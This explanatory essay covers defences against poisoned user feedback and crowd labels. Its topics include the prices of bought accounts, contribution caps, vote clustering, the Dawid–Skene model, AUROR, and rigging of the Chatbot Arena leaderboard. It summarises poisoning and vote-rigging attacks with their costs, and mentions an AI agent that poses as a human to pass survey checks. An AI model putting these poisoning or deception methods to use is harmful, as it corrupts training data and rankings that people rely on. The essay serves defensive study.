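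Imperfect barriers can still help. According to *Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012), slides by a Google engineer, Gmail required an invitation to join when it started in 2004. After Google relaxed this requirement in 2006, spam grew to more than half of Gmail's outgoing mail within months.

### What 100,000 accounts cost

Hearn put the normal price of phone-verified Google accounts at $120 to $150 per thousand. At that price, the 100,000 accounts in the example would have cost $12,000 to $15,000. Hearn considered this enough to make bulk spam from Gmail accounts unprofitable.

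Newer figures come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what vendors charge to receive a verification code by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. These are averages over many platforms, not prices for Gmail. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index gives more weight to prices at which vendors have more verifications available.

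Verification is only one part of creating an account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of websites that sell accounts, found ready-made Gmail accounts advertised from about $1.37 each.

| What the attacker buys | Price each | Price of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Google account, 2012 | $0.12–$0.15 | $12,000–$15,000 |
| Verification, UK number, 2024–25 | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Verification, US number, 2024–25 | $0.26 | $26,000 |
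| Verification, Japanese number, 2024–25 | $4.93 | $493,000 |
| Finished Gmail account, 2026 | $1.37 | $137,000 |

Getting past the cap therefore currently costs roughly $10,000 to $26,000 for British or American phone verification, and perhaps over $100,000 for finished accounts, although a large buyer might negotiate a discount. Higher prices in countries such as Japan offer little protection if a report from a British account counts as much as one from a Japanese account, because the attacker can buy British accounts.

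When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. If buyers had to pay for failed verifications, the US price would rise from $0.26 to between $0.29 and $1.24 per account. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of number, because platforms can often recognize cheap virtual numbers, while numbers on physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

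Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is true for a few hundred accounts, but in the example attack the cap raises the price of verification from $52 to $26,000, which should deter at least some spammers. A spammer who needs only a tenth of the data would still pay only about $2,900, and could also send spam from the same accounts.

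A provider can make bought accounts less useful by waiting before it trains on reports. Within a month, Google had disabled 68% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought. At that rate, if the provider waits a month and discards reports from accounts it has since disabled, an attacker needs to buy about 312,500 accounts for 100,000 to survive. But the filter then learns from users a month late, and a spam campaign may be over by then. Waiting therefore makes more sense for new accounts than for those with a long history.

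Hearn (2012), a Google engineer, explained in a mailing list message titled *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* that the company already treated young accounts more strictly. Sellers responded by charging more for "aged" accounts, which Hearn said didn't work. The market for them has survived, however. DomainTools found one shop charging $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one, so some buyers presumably think age still helps.

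A fall in account prices can also be a sign that a defence is failing. Thomas and colleagues tracked prices for several months and saw the price of phone-verified Google accounts fall by 30% to 40% as sellers exploited free internet phone services. Google blocked some numbers from these services and restricted others to one account each, and the price recovered. A provider that relies on a cap could track this price and recalculate what an attack would cost.

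### Bought accounts and hijacked ones

Limits also change how attackers work. Bursztein says the industry's widespread use of rate limits is a major reason black markets in accounts and internet addresses have grown. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) report in *BotGraph* that when Hotmail limited how many emails an account could send each day, spammers responded by opening as many accounts as they could.

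An attacker who controls many accounts needs little activity from each. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* reports that after Russia announced its parliamentary election results, an unknown attacker targeted political discussions on Twitter with 440,793 tweets from 25,860 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 17 per account. If every account had tweeted equally often, a cap of ten tweets per account would still have let through almost 60% of the total.

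Making new accounts harder to open gives attackers a reason to steal existing ones. According to Hearn, hijacking replaced bulk registration at Google in April 2010. Each day, attackers tried more than a million sets of stolen login details and got into more than 100,000 accounts. At that rate, one day of hijacking would have supplied all the accounts needed in the example. A hijacked account has a real owner, a verified phone number and perhaps years of normal use, so it passes the checks that stop newly created accounts.

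To stop hijacking, Google began estimating the risk of each login as it happened. Hearn reported a false positive rate of 0.1%, which at 2,000 to 3,000 web logins a second would mean roughly 170,000 to 260,000 false alarms a day. After two years, according to Hearn, hijacking through the web had largely disappeared from Gmail. Google later claimed that the number of compromised accounts had fallen by 99.7% since 2011. Virus Bulletin (2013) found the claim plausible given its own data, but pointed out that the statistic would not include accounts whose hijacking went unnoticed. Such accounts could cast a few false votes a month without attracting attention.

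### Finding accounts that vote alike

A hijacked account that casts ten votes may look ordinary, but thousands of accounts working for the same spammer have to vote for the same mail, and a provider can look for this pattern. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, notes that a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. Ramachandran and colleagues developed a clustering method for false votes that was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that send spam.

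BotGraph, one such method for spam senders, works in two stages. It first looks for sudden increases in the number of accounts registered from one internet address. It then looks for accounts that log in from the same places:

1. Treat each account as a point in a graph.
2. For each pair of accounts, count the networks from which both have logged in.
3. Draw a link between the two if the count reaches a threshold.
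4. Find large groups of linked accounts, and check whether their members also behave alike, for example by sending similar numbers of emails.

Spammers' accounts tend to be linked because spammers have fewer computers than accounts. Zhao and colleagues found about 50 times as many spam accounts as infected computers on an average day, so the accounts had to share computers, and they moved to different ones as some went offline.

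Random graph theory explains why this separates spammers from other users so sharply. If each pair of n accounts has a probability p of being linked, an account has an average of d = np links. The graph contains only small groups when d is below 1, but one giant group appears when d rises above 1. Among 10,000 accounts, the largest group would probably have no more than a few dozen members if d were 0.5, but about 8,000 if d were 2. In Hotmail's data, normal users generally didn't form groups of more than 100.

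Zhao and colleagues applied BotGraph to two months of records covering more than 500 million Hotmail users. It identified over 26 million spam accounts with a false positive rate of 0.44%. The simple check for sudden increases in registrations found more than 20 million accounts, so a provider should probably start with that check. The graph added accounts that spammers had registered more cautiously. Building the graph for one month of data took 240 computers an hour and a half.

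A provider could apply the same reasoning to votes by linking two accounts if both have voted "not spam" on mail from at least two of the same senders. Suppose the attacker's 100,000 accounts each vote for ten senders, chosen at random from the 50 the attacker uses. Any two of these accounts then have a 65% chance of being linked. If the 500,000 honest users each vote for two of 100,000 senders at random, only about one in 10,000 will be linked to another honest user.

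Using more senders makes the accounts harder to link but also spreads the votes more thinly:

| Senders the attacker uses | Average links per hostile account | False votes per sender |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 50 |

The attacker could still benefit from 50 votes for a sender that few honest users have reported. But maintaining 20,000 senders takes money and work, and the provider can also compare the content of their messages. Clustering and caps work well together because the cap forces the attacker to use many accounts, and clustering finds a large group more easily.

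Honest votes are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. Thousands of people may mark newsletters from the same two shops as "not spam", which would link them all. The provider could ignore very popular senders, or require further evidence such as shared login locations. BotGraph reduces a similar problem by counting several shared IP addresses within one network as a single match, so people who use the same company's internet connection are less likely to look like a coordinated group.

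When a provider finds a group of false voters, it should discard their votes but be careful about punishing the sender who benefited from them. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalized. If false "not spam" votes automatically got a sender blocked, a business could get a competitor blocked by buying false votes for the competitor's mail.

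### Testing the new filter before release

Some false reports will get past these controls, so the provider also needs to check the filter it has trained. In a dark launch, the new filter runs on the same traffic as the old one, but only the old one decides what users see. The provider can then look at the messages that the two filters classify differently.

Suppose that, in a sample of 10 million messages, the new filter would deliver 30,000 that the old one blocks and block 20,000 that the old one delivers. This disagreement rate of 0.5% might be normal after retraining, but as with skew tests, the overall change matters less than where it is concentrated. If 25,000 of the newly accepted messages come from one group of senders that recently received many "not spam" votes, somebody should investigate before the release.

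Bursztein also suggests testing the new filter on past data or on a small part of the live traffic. A live test shows how users react, but it exposes some of them to a filter that may be poisoned, so it makes sense to do the dark launch first.

These comparisons don't need correct labels, but they show only that the filter has changed, and many changes will be improvements. Comparing each filter with the previous one can also miss slow poisoning, for the same reason that daily skew tests can. Comparing it with an older filter as well would help.

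Before releasing a new filter, the provider checks that it accurately classifies the trusted set of known attacks and normal content, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. Someone other than the users should verify the set's labels, since a trusted set built from "not spam" reports could contain the same false labels as the training data.

Because a targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy, the provider should set a minimum accuracy for each type of spam and include enough examples of each in the set. If a campaign is too new to appear there, the dark launch is more likely to reveal the problem.

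### What limits cost honest users

Limits per internet address can do a lot of harm because many people may share one address. If 5,000 university students share an address and send two reports each, a cap of ten discards 9,990 of their 10,000 reports. Addresses can also be much cheaper for an attacker than accounts. Thomas and colleagues found sellers offering access to 15,000 to 30,000 addresses for $250 a month. At that price, the 100,000 addresses needed to supply half of the data in the example would have cost about $800 to $1,700. Okta has since found shops that sell account-related products alongside residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections.

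Douceur warned in 2002 that systems using internet addresses as identities depend on how other organizations assign those addresses, and that a technical change could undermine the systems' security. A provider can still use addresses as evidence without setting the same cap for all of them. BotGraph compares the number of registrations from an address with that address's history, so a university's address doesn't look suspicious just because it usually has many registrations.

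Restrictions on phone numbers can also affect honest people. When Google acted against the cheap accounts, it limited numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies to one account each, so family members who shared a phone could no longer use its number to verify separate accounts. Even at the conventional phone companies that sellers abused most, 91% to 99% of accounts were good.

A cap doesn't stop a large crowd of real people who each contribute a little. In 2017, users of the website 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. If each person left one rating, a cap of one per person would not have excluded any of them. Bursztein therefore advises against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly and recommends combining it with other evidence.

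Caps also reduce the influence of the most useful contributors. Hearn described the quality of individual abuse reports as wildly uneven, and noted that people press "report spam" on messages that aren't spam. An experienced user who files 200 careful reports may know more than 100 people who file two each, but a cap of ten reports per account discards 95% of that user's reports.

The security company Cloudmark took almost the opposite approach. Its *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a service for about 180 million people that aims to identify a new spam attack from the first few reports. According to its *White Papers*, the service bases each reporter's reputation on how accurately they have identified unwanted content. This gives experts more influence and lets the filter react faster, but it also makes an account with a good reputation more valuable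 to a hijacker. Hearn likewise warned that "trusted partners" have an incentive to become untrustworthy.

A provider could combine the two approaches by raising the cap for accurate contributors without removing it. In the example, a cap of 100 for contributors with a long, accurate record would let the experienced user's reports count ten times as much as before. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 of these accounts, the accounts could supply about 9% of the data, compared with 1% under the ordinary cap. The provider would have to decide whether the extra reports were worth that risk.

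## Labelling crowds: estimating how reliable each worker is

Unlike a webmail provider, which can't choose who reports a message, a company that pays a crowd to label data can ask several people about the same item and compare their answers. This costs more, but it shows which workers tend to be wrong, so the company can trust them less instead of only limiting how much each worker contributes.

### Majority voting

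The simplest way to combine the answers is to take the most common one. If honest workers are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, asking more of them quickly improves the result. It also reduces the harm from hostile workers:

| Workers per item | Majority correct, all honest | Majority correct, a fifth always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 82% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 93% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 97% |

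If one of the five workers labelling each item is a liar, the error rate triples from 6% to 18%. Asking 15 people lowers it to about 7% but triples the labelling bill. Majority voting counts a careful expert's and a liar's votes equally, so a company that can tell them apart should need fewer labels.

### Hidden test questions

One way to tell them apart is to mix in some items whose answers the company already knows. Workers can't see which items are tests, and the company discards the labels of anyone who gets too many wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the pass rates are:

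| Test questions | Pass mark | Honest worker (80% accurate) passes | Random guesser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 5% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |

A short test therefore either admits many guessers or rejects many honest workers. A test with 20 questions works much better, but the company pays for answers it already has. If a worker labels only 50 real items, the 20 test questions add 40% to the cost.

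Test questions easily catch a worker who always lies, but they are much weaker against one who lies about one item in twenty. If the questions are a fair sample of the items, that worker will lie on at least one of ten questions 40% of the time, and a single wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. If the worker lies only about one company's products and no question mentions that company, the test won't detect the lies.

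### The Dawid–Skene model

A company can also estimate reliability without knowing any true answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for medical records, where several observers may record the same patient differently and nobody knows the correct entry. The method estimates an error table for each observer, which shows how likely they are to give each possible answer for each true answer.

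With two possible labels, "positive" and "negative", each worker's table needs only two numbers. Let α be the probability that the worker labels a positive item "positive", and β the probability that the worker labels a negative item "negative". The method works as follows:

1. For each item, start with a guess w, the probability that it is positive. The share of workers who chose "positive" will do.
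2. Estimate each worker's α by adding up w for the items that the worker called positive, and dividing by the sum of w for all the items that the worker labelled. Estimate β in the same way from the "negative" labels, using 1 − w. Estimate p, the overall share of positive items, as the average of w.
3. Update each guess with Bayes' rule: w = pA / [pA + (1 − p)B]. A is the probability of the item's labels if it is positive, and B is their probability if it is negative. Each is the product of the individual workers' probabilities.
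4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal label four tweets about a company:

| Tweet | Ann | Ben | Cal | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | positive | positive | negative | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | negative | negative | positive | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | negative | positive | positive | 0.67 | 0.64 |

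The starting guesses add up to 2.67, so p is 0.67. Ann called tweets 1 and 2 positive, and their guesses add up to 1.67, so Ann's α is 1.67/2.67, or 0.625. The full error tables are:

| Worker | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Cal | 0.75 | 0.25 |

According to this table, Cal says "positive" 75% of the time whether or not the tweet is positive, so Cal's answers carry no information and cancel out of Bayes' rule. Only Cal had called tweet 2 negative, so tweet 2 rises from 0.67 to 0.90. For tweet 4, A is 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.246 and B is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.281, which gives w = 0.64.

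The majority called tweet 4 positive, but its w falls to 0.53 in the second round and 0.41 in the third, so the model ends up with Ann's label. Four tweets are far too few to justify that much confidence in one worker. With hundreds of labels per worker, the estimates are much more reliable.

The model can also use answers from workers who are usually wrong. If α and β are both 0.1, a "positive" from that worker is as strong a sign of a negative item as a "negative" from a worker who is right 90% of the time. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) took two real datasets and added workers who always lied. The accuracy of majority voting fell almost in proportion to the number of liars. Dawid–Skene was among the most resistant of the eight methods tested, but its accuracy dropped to about zero when the hostile share passed 40% to 50%, presumably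 because the model then rated the liars as reliable and reversed the honest workers' answers.

A simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) had a similar result. With 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until about 35% were hostile, although their results varied more from run to run as the hostile share grew. Weighted majority voting did worse than a plain majority vote once the hostile share reached about 30%.

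Dawid–Skene can also fail without any attack. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with majority voting. When most workers are spammers and a few are experts, Dawid–Skene, unlike majority voting, identifies the experts. But when workers are good at only one type of item, it also gives their answers high weight on the other type and gets those items wrong, a weakness that hostile workers can exploit.

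### Honest on most items, false on a few

Suppose a worker labels 200 items, 190 correctly and 10 with deliberate lies. The model estimates this worker's accuracy at about 95%, compared with 80% for an ordinary honest worker. Bayes' rule gives a worker with accuracy a the weight ln[a/(1 − a)], which is 2.9 for the liar and 1.4 for the honest worker. If two such liars target the same ten items, they outweigh four honest workers who all disagree with them, although they would lose a majority vote by four to two.

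*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how much damage this can do to Dawid–Skene. The simulated attacker could see all the honest labels and knew the method. In one dataset, 64 honest workers had judged whether 2,134 photographed smiles were genuine. When 27% of the workers were hostile, nearly half of the final labels changed. Hostile workers who contradicted the apparent answer every time had very little effect, because the model rated them as unreliable.

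The same attack changed no more than about 2% of the labels in a set of tweets. Each tweet had 20 labels, while each smile had about eight, and honest workers probably also disagree more about smiles. A company can use its own data to find the items where honest workers are split, and buy extra labels for them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, asked whether an attacker needs to know how the company combines labels. They designed attacks against one method and tried them on others, adding five hostile workers to each of four real datasets with 76 to 176 honest workers. The table shows the share of correct final labels that became wrong:

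| Task | Honest labels per item | Majority voting, attack designed for it | Dawid–Skene, same attack | Majority voting, attack designed for Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 10 | 38% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 26% | 0.4% | 19% | 31% |
| Opinions about companies | 20 | 11% | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 54% | 6% | 47% | 93% |

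Dawid–Skene was almost immune to attacks designed for majority voting, but attacks designed for Dawid–Skene harmed it more than they harmed majority voting. Those attacks still worked on majority voting, so keeping the method secret gives little protection.

Only 3% to 6% of the workers were hostile, but they had more influence than that share suggests because each labelled half of the items. In the product dataset, each hostile worker supplied about 4,160 labels, while the average honest worker supplied 142. The five hostile workers therefore contributed about 45% of all the labels. If the company had accepted at most 300 labels from each worker, their share would have been about 6%. Under majority voting, they could then have overturned a unanimous label from three honest workers on at most 375 of the 8,315 items. Contributor limits therefore seem at least as important here as the choice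 of method.

The attacker also chose which items to label, as many platforms allow. Assigning items at random makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate on chosen targets, but it isn't enough by itself, since Miao and colleagues assigned items at random and their attack still worked.

Hiding the honest workers' labels seems to help more. When the attacker could see those labels for only 30% of the items, the attack changed less than 2% of the correct labels in every dataset. The hostile workers also labelled fewer items in that test, so secrecy may not be the only reason. Still, keeping the labels secret costs a company very little. The high figures in the table are best read as a worst case.

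Hidden test questions did not reliably expose the hostile workers. On a ten-question test, Chen and colleagues found that hostile workers' average scores ranged from 74% to 91% across four datasets, and honest workers' from 79% to 84%. The hostile workers scored higher in only two of the datasets, although the paper describes them as scoring higher on average. In the other two they scored about nine points lower, a gap too small for a ten-question test to detect.

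### Numerical labels

When labels are numbers, such as a score for how much surprise a text expresses, companies can use a weighted average instead of a vote. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied two such methods. One of them, CRH, gives each worker the weight

weight = ln(total squared distance of all workers' scores from the averages / this worker's squared distance)

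It then recalculates the averages with the new weights and repeats, much as Dawid–Skene does.

They tested it on 700 texts that 38 people had scored from −100 to 100, with ten scores for each text. When 10% of the workers were hostile, the average squared change in the results for 60 targeted texts was 93.69, or a typical change of about 10 points on the 200-point scale. Under their settings, each targeted text received only one hostile score alongside the ten honest ones. In a test with 20% hostile workers, the method gave them higher weights than the honest workers.

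Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. One sorts the scores for an item, divides them into four or five groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages, so a few extreme scores affect only one or two groups. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most, which resembles testing the effect of each email on a spam filter. This second defence did better, but the defender had to know how many workers were hostile. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% hostile sources, the median defence still had an average squared error of 14.57, the square root of which is almost 4 degrees.

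### Choosing a method

No single method is best against every attack. In tests by Tahmasebian and colleagues, Dawid–Skene did well against workers who always lied. It was among the worst at protecting targeted items from workers who were honest about everything else, though its overall accuracy remained high. A version of majority voting that penalizes workers according to their answers on disputed items did much better on the targeted items, as did a neural network that combines labels without explicitly scoring each worker.

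A company could run both majority voting and Dawid–Skene with little extra work, because it already has the labels. Someone should check any item on which the two methods disagree. The company could also limit the weight that any worker can earn. In the earlier example, capping each weight at 1.4 would stop two trusted liars from outweighing four honest workers. The cap would also reduce the influence of real experts, so it suits tasks in which most honest workers are about equally good.

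### Why it helps to know who sent what

Simply recording which labels came from the same person can greatly reduce the damage. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) proved this for estimating a distribution, such as the share of each label in a dataset. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean when they mistype. Each person provides too little data to learn from alone, and a group of users might try to make the keyboard suggest something embarrassing.

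Suppose each source supplies a batch of k samples, and a share ε of the sources is hostile. If nobody knows which samples came from the same source, an error of order ε is unavoidable. With batches, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k. For ε = 10%, this gives:

| Samples per source | ε/√k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 25 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.5% |

Suppose half of all items are positive and each worker labels 100 items chosen at random. An honest worker's share of positive labels then has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the labels are anonymous, the hostile 10% of workers can call everything positive and move the overall share from 50% to 55%. If the company knows who sent each label, a worker with 100% positives stands out. To stay within two standard deviations, a hostile worker can report at most 60% positives, which moves the overall share by only 1 point. With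 400 labels per worker, the honest range is half as wide, so hostile workers can move the overall share by only half a point.

The figures in the table are illustrative. Qiao and Valiant proved that their method reaches this accuracy, up to a constant factor, when fewer than 1 in 900 sources are hostile. They also proved that no method can do better than ε/√(2k) for any hostile share below half. Their method needs a number of sources proportional to (n + k)/ε², where n is the number of possible labels, and its running time grows exponentially with n. This growth hardly matters for two labels, but it makes the method impractical for a vocabulary of thousands of words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) later gave much faster methods that come close to the best possible error.

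All of this assumes that honest sources draw from nearly the same distribution. If they don't, a hostile worker can pass as an honest one with unusual data. When honest sources' distributions can differ from the true one by up to η, no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k). With η = 5%, that limit is at least 10% however many samples each source supplies, so most of the benefit is lost. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) mentions crowdsourcing as an application and allows for slight differences between honest users.

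A company can make the assumption closer to true by assigning items at random and giving everyone the same clear instructions. If workers choose their own items, an honest person who labels only complaints will give far more negative labels than average. The theorem's guarantee covers only the overall distribution, so the remaining false labels could still all concern the same bank.

### AUROR: finding hostile users without seeing their data

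The same reasoning applies when users train a model together without sharing their data. Each user's device calculates how the shared model should change to fit that user's data, then sends only those changes, with random noise added for privacy, to a server that combines them with other users' changes. The server receives no examples or labels, so it can't compare answers to the same item, but it can match each set of changes to the user who sent it.

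In *AUROR*, Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) simulated 30 users with 2,000 handwritten digits each, and another 30 with 1,300 pictures of traffic signs each. Hostile users labelled one kind of picture as another. With 30% of the users hostile and no defence, the model gave the targeted digits the attacker's chosen label 96% of the time on average.

AUROR looks for hostile users as follows:

1. For each of the model's parameters, collect the changes that all users sent during the first ten rounds of training.
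2. Divide the users into two groups according to those changes.
3. If the two groups are far enough apart, treat the parameter as informative and mark the smaller group as suspicious.
4. Remove any user who is in the suspicious group for more than half of the informative parameters, and train again.

AUROR found all the hostile users when they made up 10% to 30% of the total. With them removed, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the model's accuracy was at most 3 percentage points lower than without an attack. Honest users rarely came close to removal. In one test, two of them were in the suspicious group for 3 of 64 informative parameters.

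Detection became unreliable when hostile users falsified only a small part of their data. With 14% of each hostile user's digits falsified, the results for one pair of digits were:

| Hostile users | Detected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 21% |
| 20% | 0% | 34% |
| 30% | 74% | 54% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers can evade AUROR only by making the attack too weak to achieve its purpose. That seems too optimistic, because misreading a third of the targeted digits could be serious in many applications. When the hostile users falsified 20% of their data instead, AUROR again detected all of them.

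The experiments also gave every user data from the same collection. Real users have different handwriting and live in places with different traffic signs, so honest users may form separate groups, and AUROR could mistake a small group for attackers. The separation thresholds also differed between the two datasets, so a developer would need clean data from typical users to set them.

### When workers use AI to answer

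Test questions and agreement between workers are less informative if AI writes the answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. Language models have improved since then, so a company should assume that the usual checks no longer show that a person is answering.

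This may not matter much for some labelling tasks. If the company wants to know whether two product descriptions match, a model that passes the test questions may also label the rest accurately. But if the company is collecting people's preferences to train a language model, it is paying for human opinions, and it can't use questions with known answers to tell whether an opinion came from a person or a model.

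AI also makes it cheaper for one person to run many accounts that pass every test and lie about a few chosen items. Passing hidden tests used to take some human effort for each account, which limited how many a person could run. A model can now do that work for very little money, so the company has to rely more on checking identities and limiting each contributor.

Even without an attack, workers who use the same model make the same mistakes. If three of the five people who label an item copy a model's answer, the majority label is always the model's answer. Dawid–Skene multiplies the workers' probabilities as if their mistakes were independent. If there are two equally common labels and three workers with 90% accuracy agree, it calculates the odds that they are right as 729 to 1. If all three copied the same answer, the odds are only 9 to 1.

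Shared mistakes can help a company find such workers. Two independent workers who each get 4 of 20 test questions wrong will make the same mistake on 0.8 questions on average, while two who use the same model may share all four. Honest workers also share mistakes on hard questions, so the company should compare the number each pair shares with the number that is normal for those questions. It can also give the test to the most popular models and check whether a worker's mistakes match theirs. That won't identify someone who uses a different model or rewrites some of the answers, so for small, important datasets it may be safer to employ people the company knows.

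## Chatbot Arena: protecting a public vote

A website that accepts votes from anyone has less control over its contributors than a company that pays a crowd, which can choose its workers and test them. When voters judge which of two answers is better, there may also be no correct vote to compare theirs with. The best-known example of such a site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

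Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI companies use the rankings in their marketing, and other people bet on them. Struct's *will google have the top ai model on march 31* lists a betting market, with a volume of $936,000, on which company would have the highest Arena score at noon on 31 March 2025. At least one person claimed online to have rigged votes to win similar bets, but Arena's operator disputed the claim.

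A false vote distorts the ranking and can also become a false label in training data, where it works like a flipped preference pair. The operator has released sets of votes for research, including one with 140,000 conversations (LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*). Under the site's policy (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*), it also shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. The two main studies of vote rigging measured only its effect on the ranking and did not train a model on the rigged votes. Because those votes favoured one model's answers on every subject, they would presumably teach a new model to imitate that model's style rather than repeat a particular falsehood.

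### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the system used for chess players. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the probability that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

A model rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of their battles. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes.

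False votes change a model's rating most when the model has few votes. Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 battles against average opponents. An attacker who adds 100 false wins raises its rating by about 32 points. If the model had won 25,000 of 50,000 battles, the same 100 votes would raise its rating by only 0.7 points. Arena's policy is to list a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and a higher minimum would give new models more protection.

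Differences between the top models' scores can be tiny. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The site's original method, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose ratings are clearly higher, given statistical uncertainty, so nearly tied models share a rank. Shared ranks don't help when a bet or an advertisement depends on the raw score.

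### How many false votes it takes

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using 1.67 million real votes from 477,322 users. They worked with the site's developers and did not touch the live ranking. The simulated attacker recognized the target model 95% of the time, voted for or against it, and abstained when it did not seem to be present. Because the site picks models largely at random, the attacker had to ask many questions for each vote:

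| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Among the top five models, moving a model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight possible cases. Pushing the third-placed model down was harder, probably in part because it had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as each of the models ranked next to it.

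Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, pointed out that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in battles between other models, because the site fits all the ratings together. In their simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model about 4 places when the attacker voted only in its battles, and about 10 when the attacker also used the other battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

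That test assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 existing votes, the targets rose by an average of 5 places when the attacker had the full voting history, and by about 3 with only the public ratings. These simulations show that the ranking is easy to move if nobody stops the false votes, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so. In January 2025, the operator reported no known attempts.

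### Raising the price of an attack

Huang and colleagues propose judging each defence by how much it adds to the cost of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + price of recognizing the target

N is the number of actions (questions or votes, depending on what the site limits) that the attack needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate the last term at up to $440, which is almost the whole cost of the attack if the site has no defences.

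The table applies the formula to the attack that moves a model from second place to first. Account and address prices come from the webmail section, and the CAPTCHA row uses an assumed solving-service price of $2 per thousand.

| Defence | What the attacker has to buy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | a way to recognize the target | $440 |
| Login, no limit | 1 account at $1.37 | $441 |
| CAPTCHA for every question | 45,000 solutions | $530 |
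| 20 questions per internet address | 2,250 addresses, at most $250 | $690 |
| Login, 20 questions per account | 2,250 accounts | about $3,520 |
| No repeated questions | 45,000 new questions at $2.20 | $99,000 |

Together, login and a limit multiply the attacker's cost by eight. Login alone does almost nothing, and a limit alone does little because addresses are so cheap. The site has to limit questions as well as votes. If it allowed unlimited questions but only 20 votes per account, the attacker could cast all 696 votes from 35 accounts, for about $48. Honest users in the dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a limit of 20 votes would affect few of them. Limiting questions would be more of a nuisance, since many people visit to use the models for free. Login may also change who votes and what they ask, because they would no longer be anonymous.

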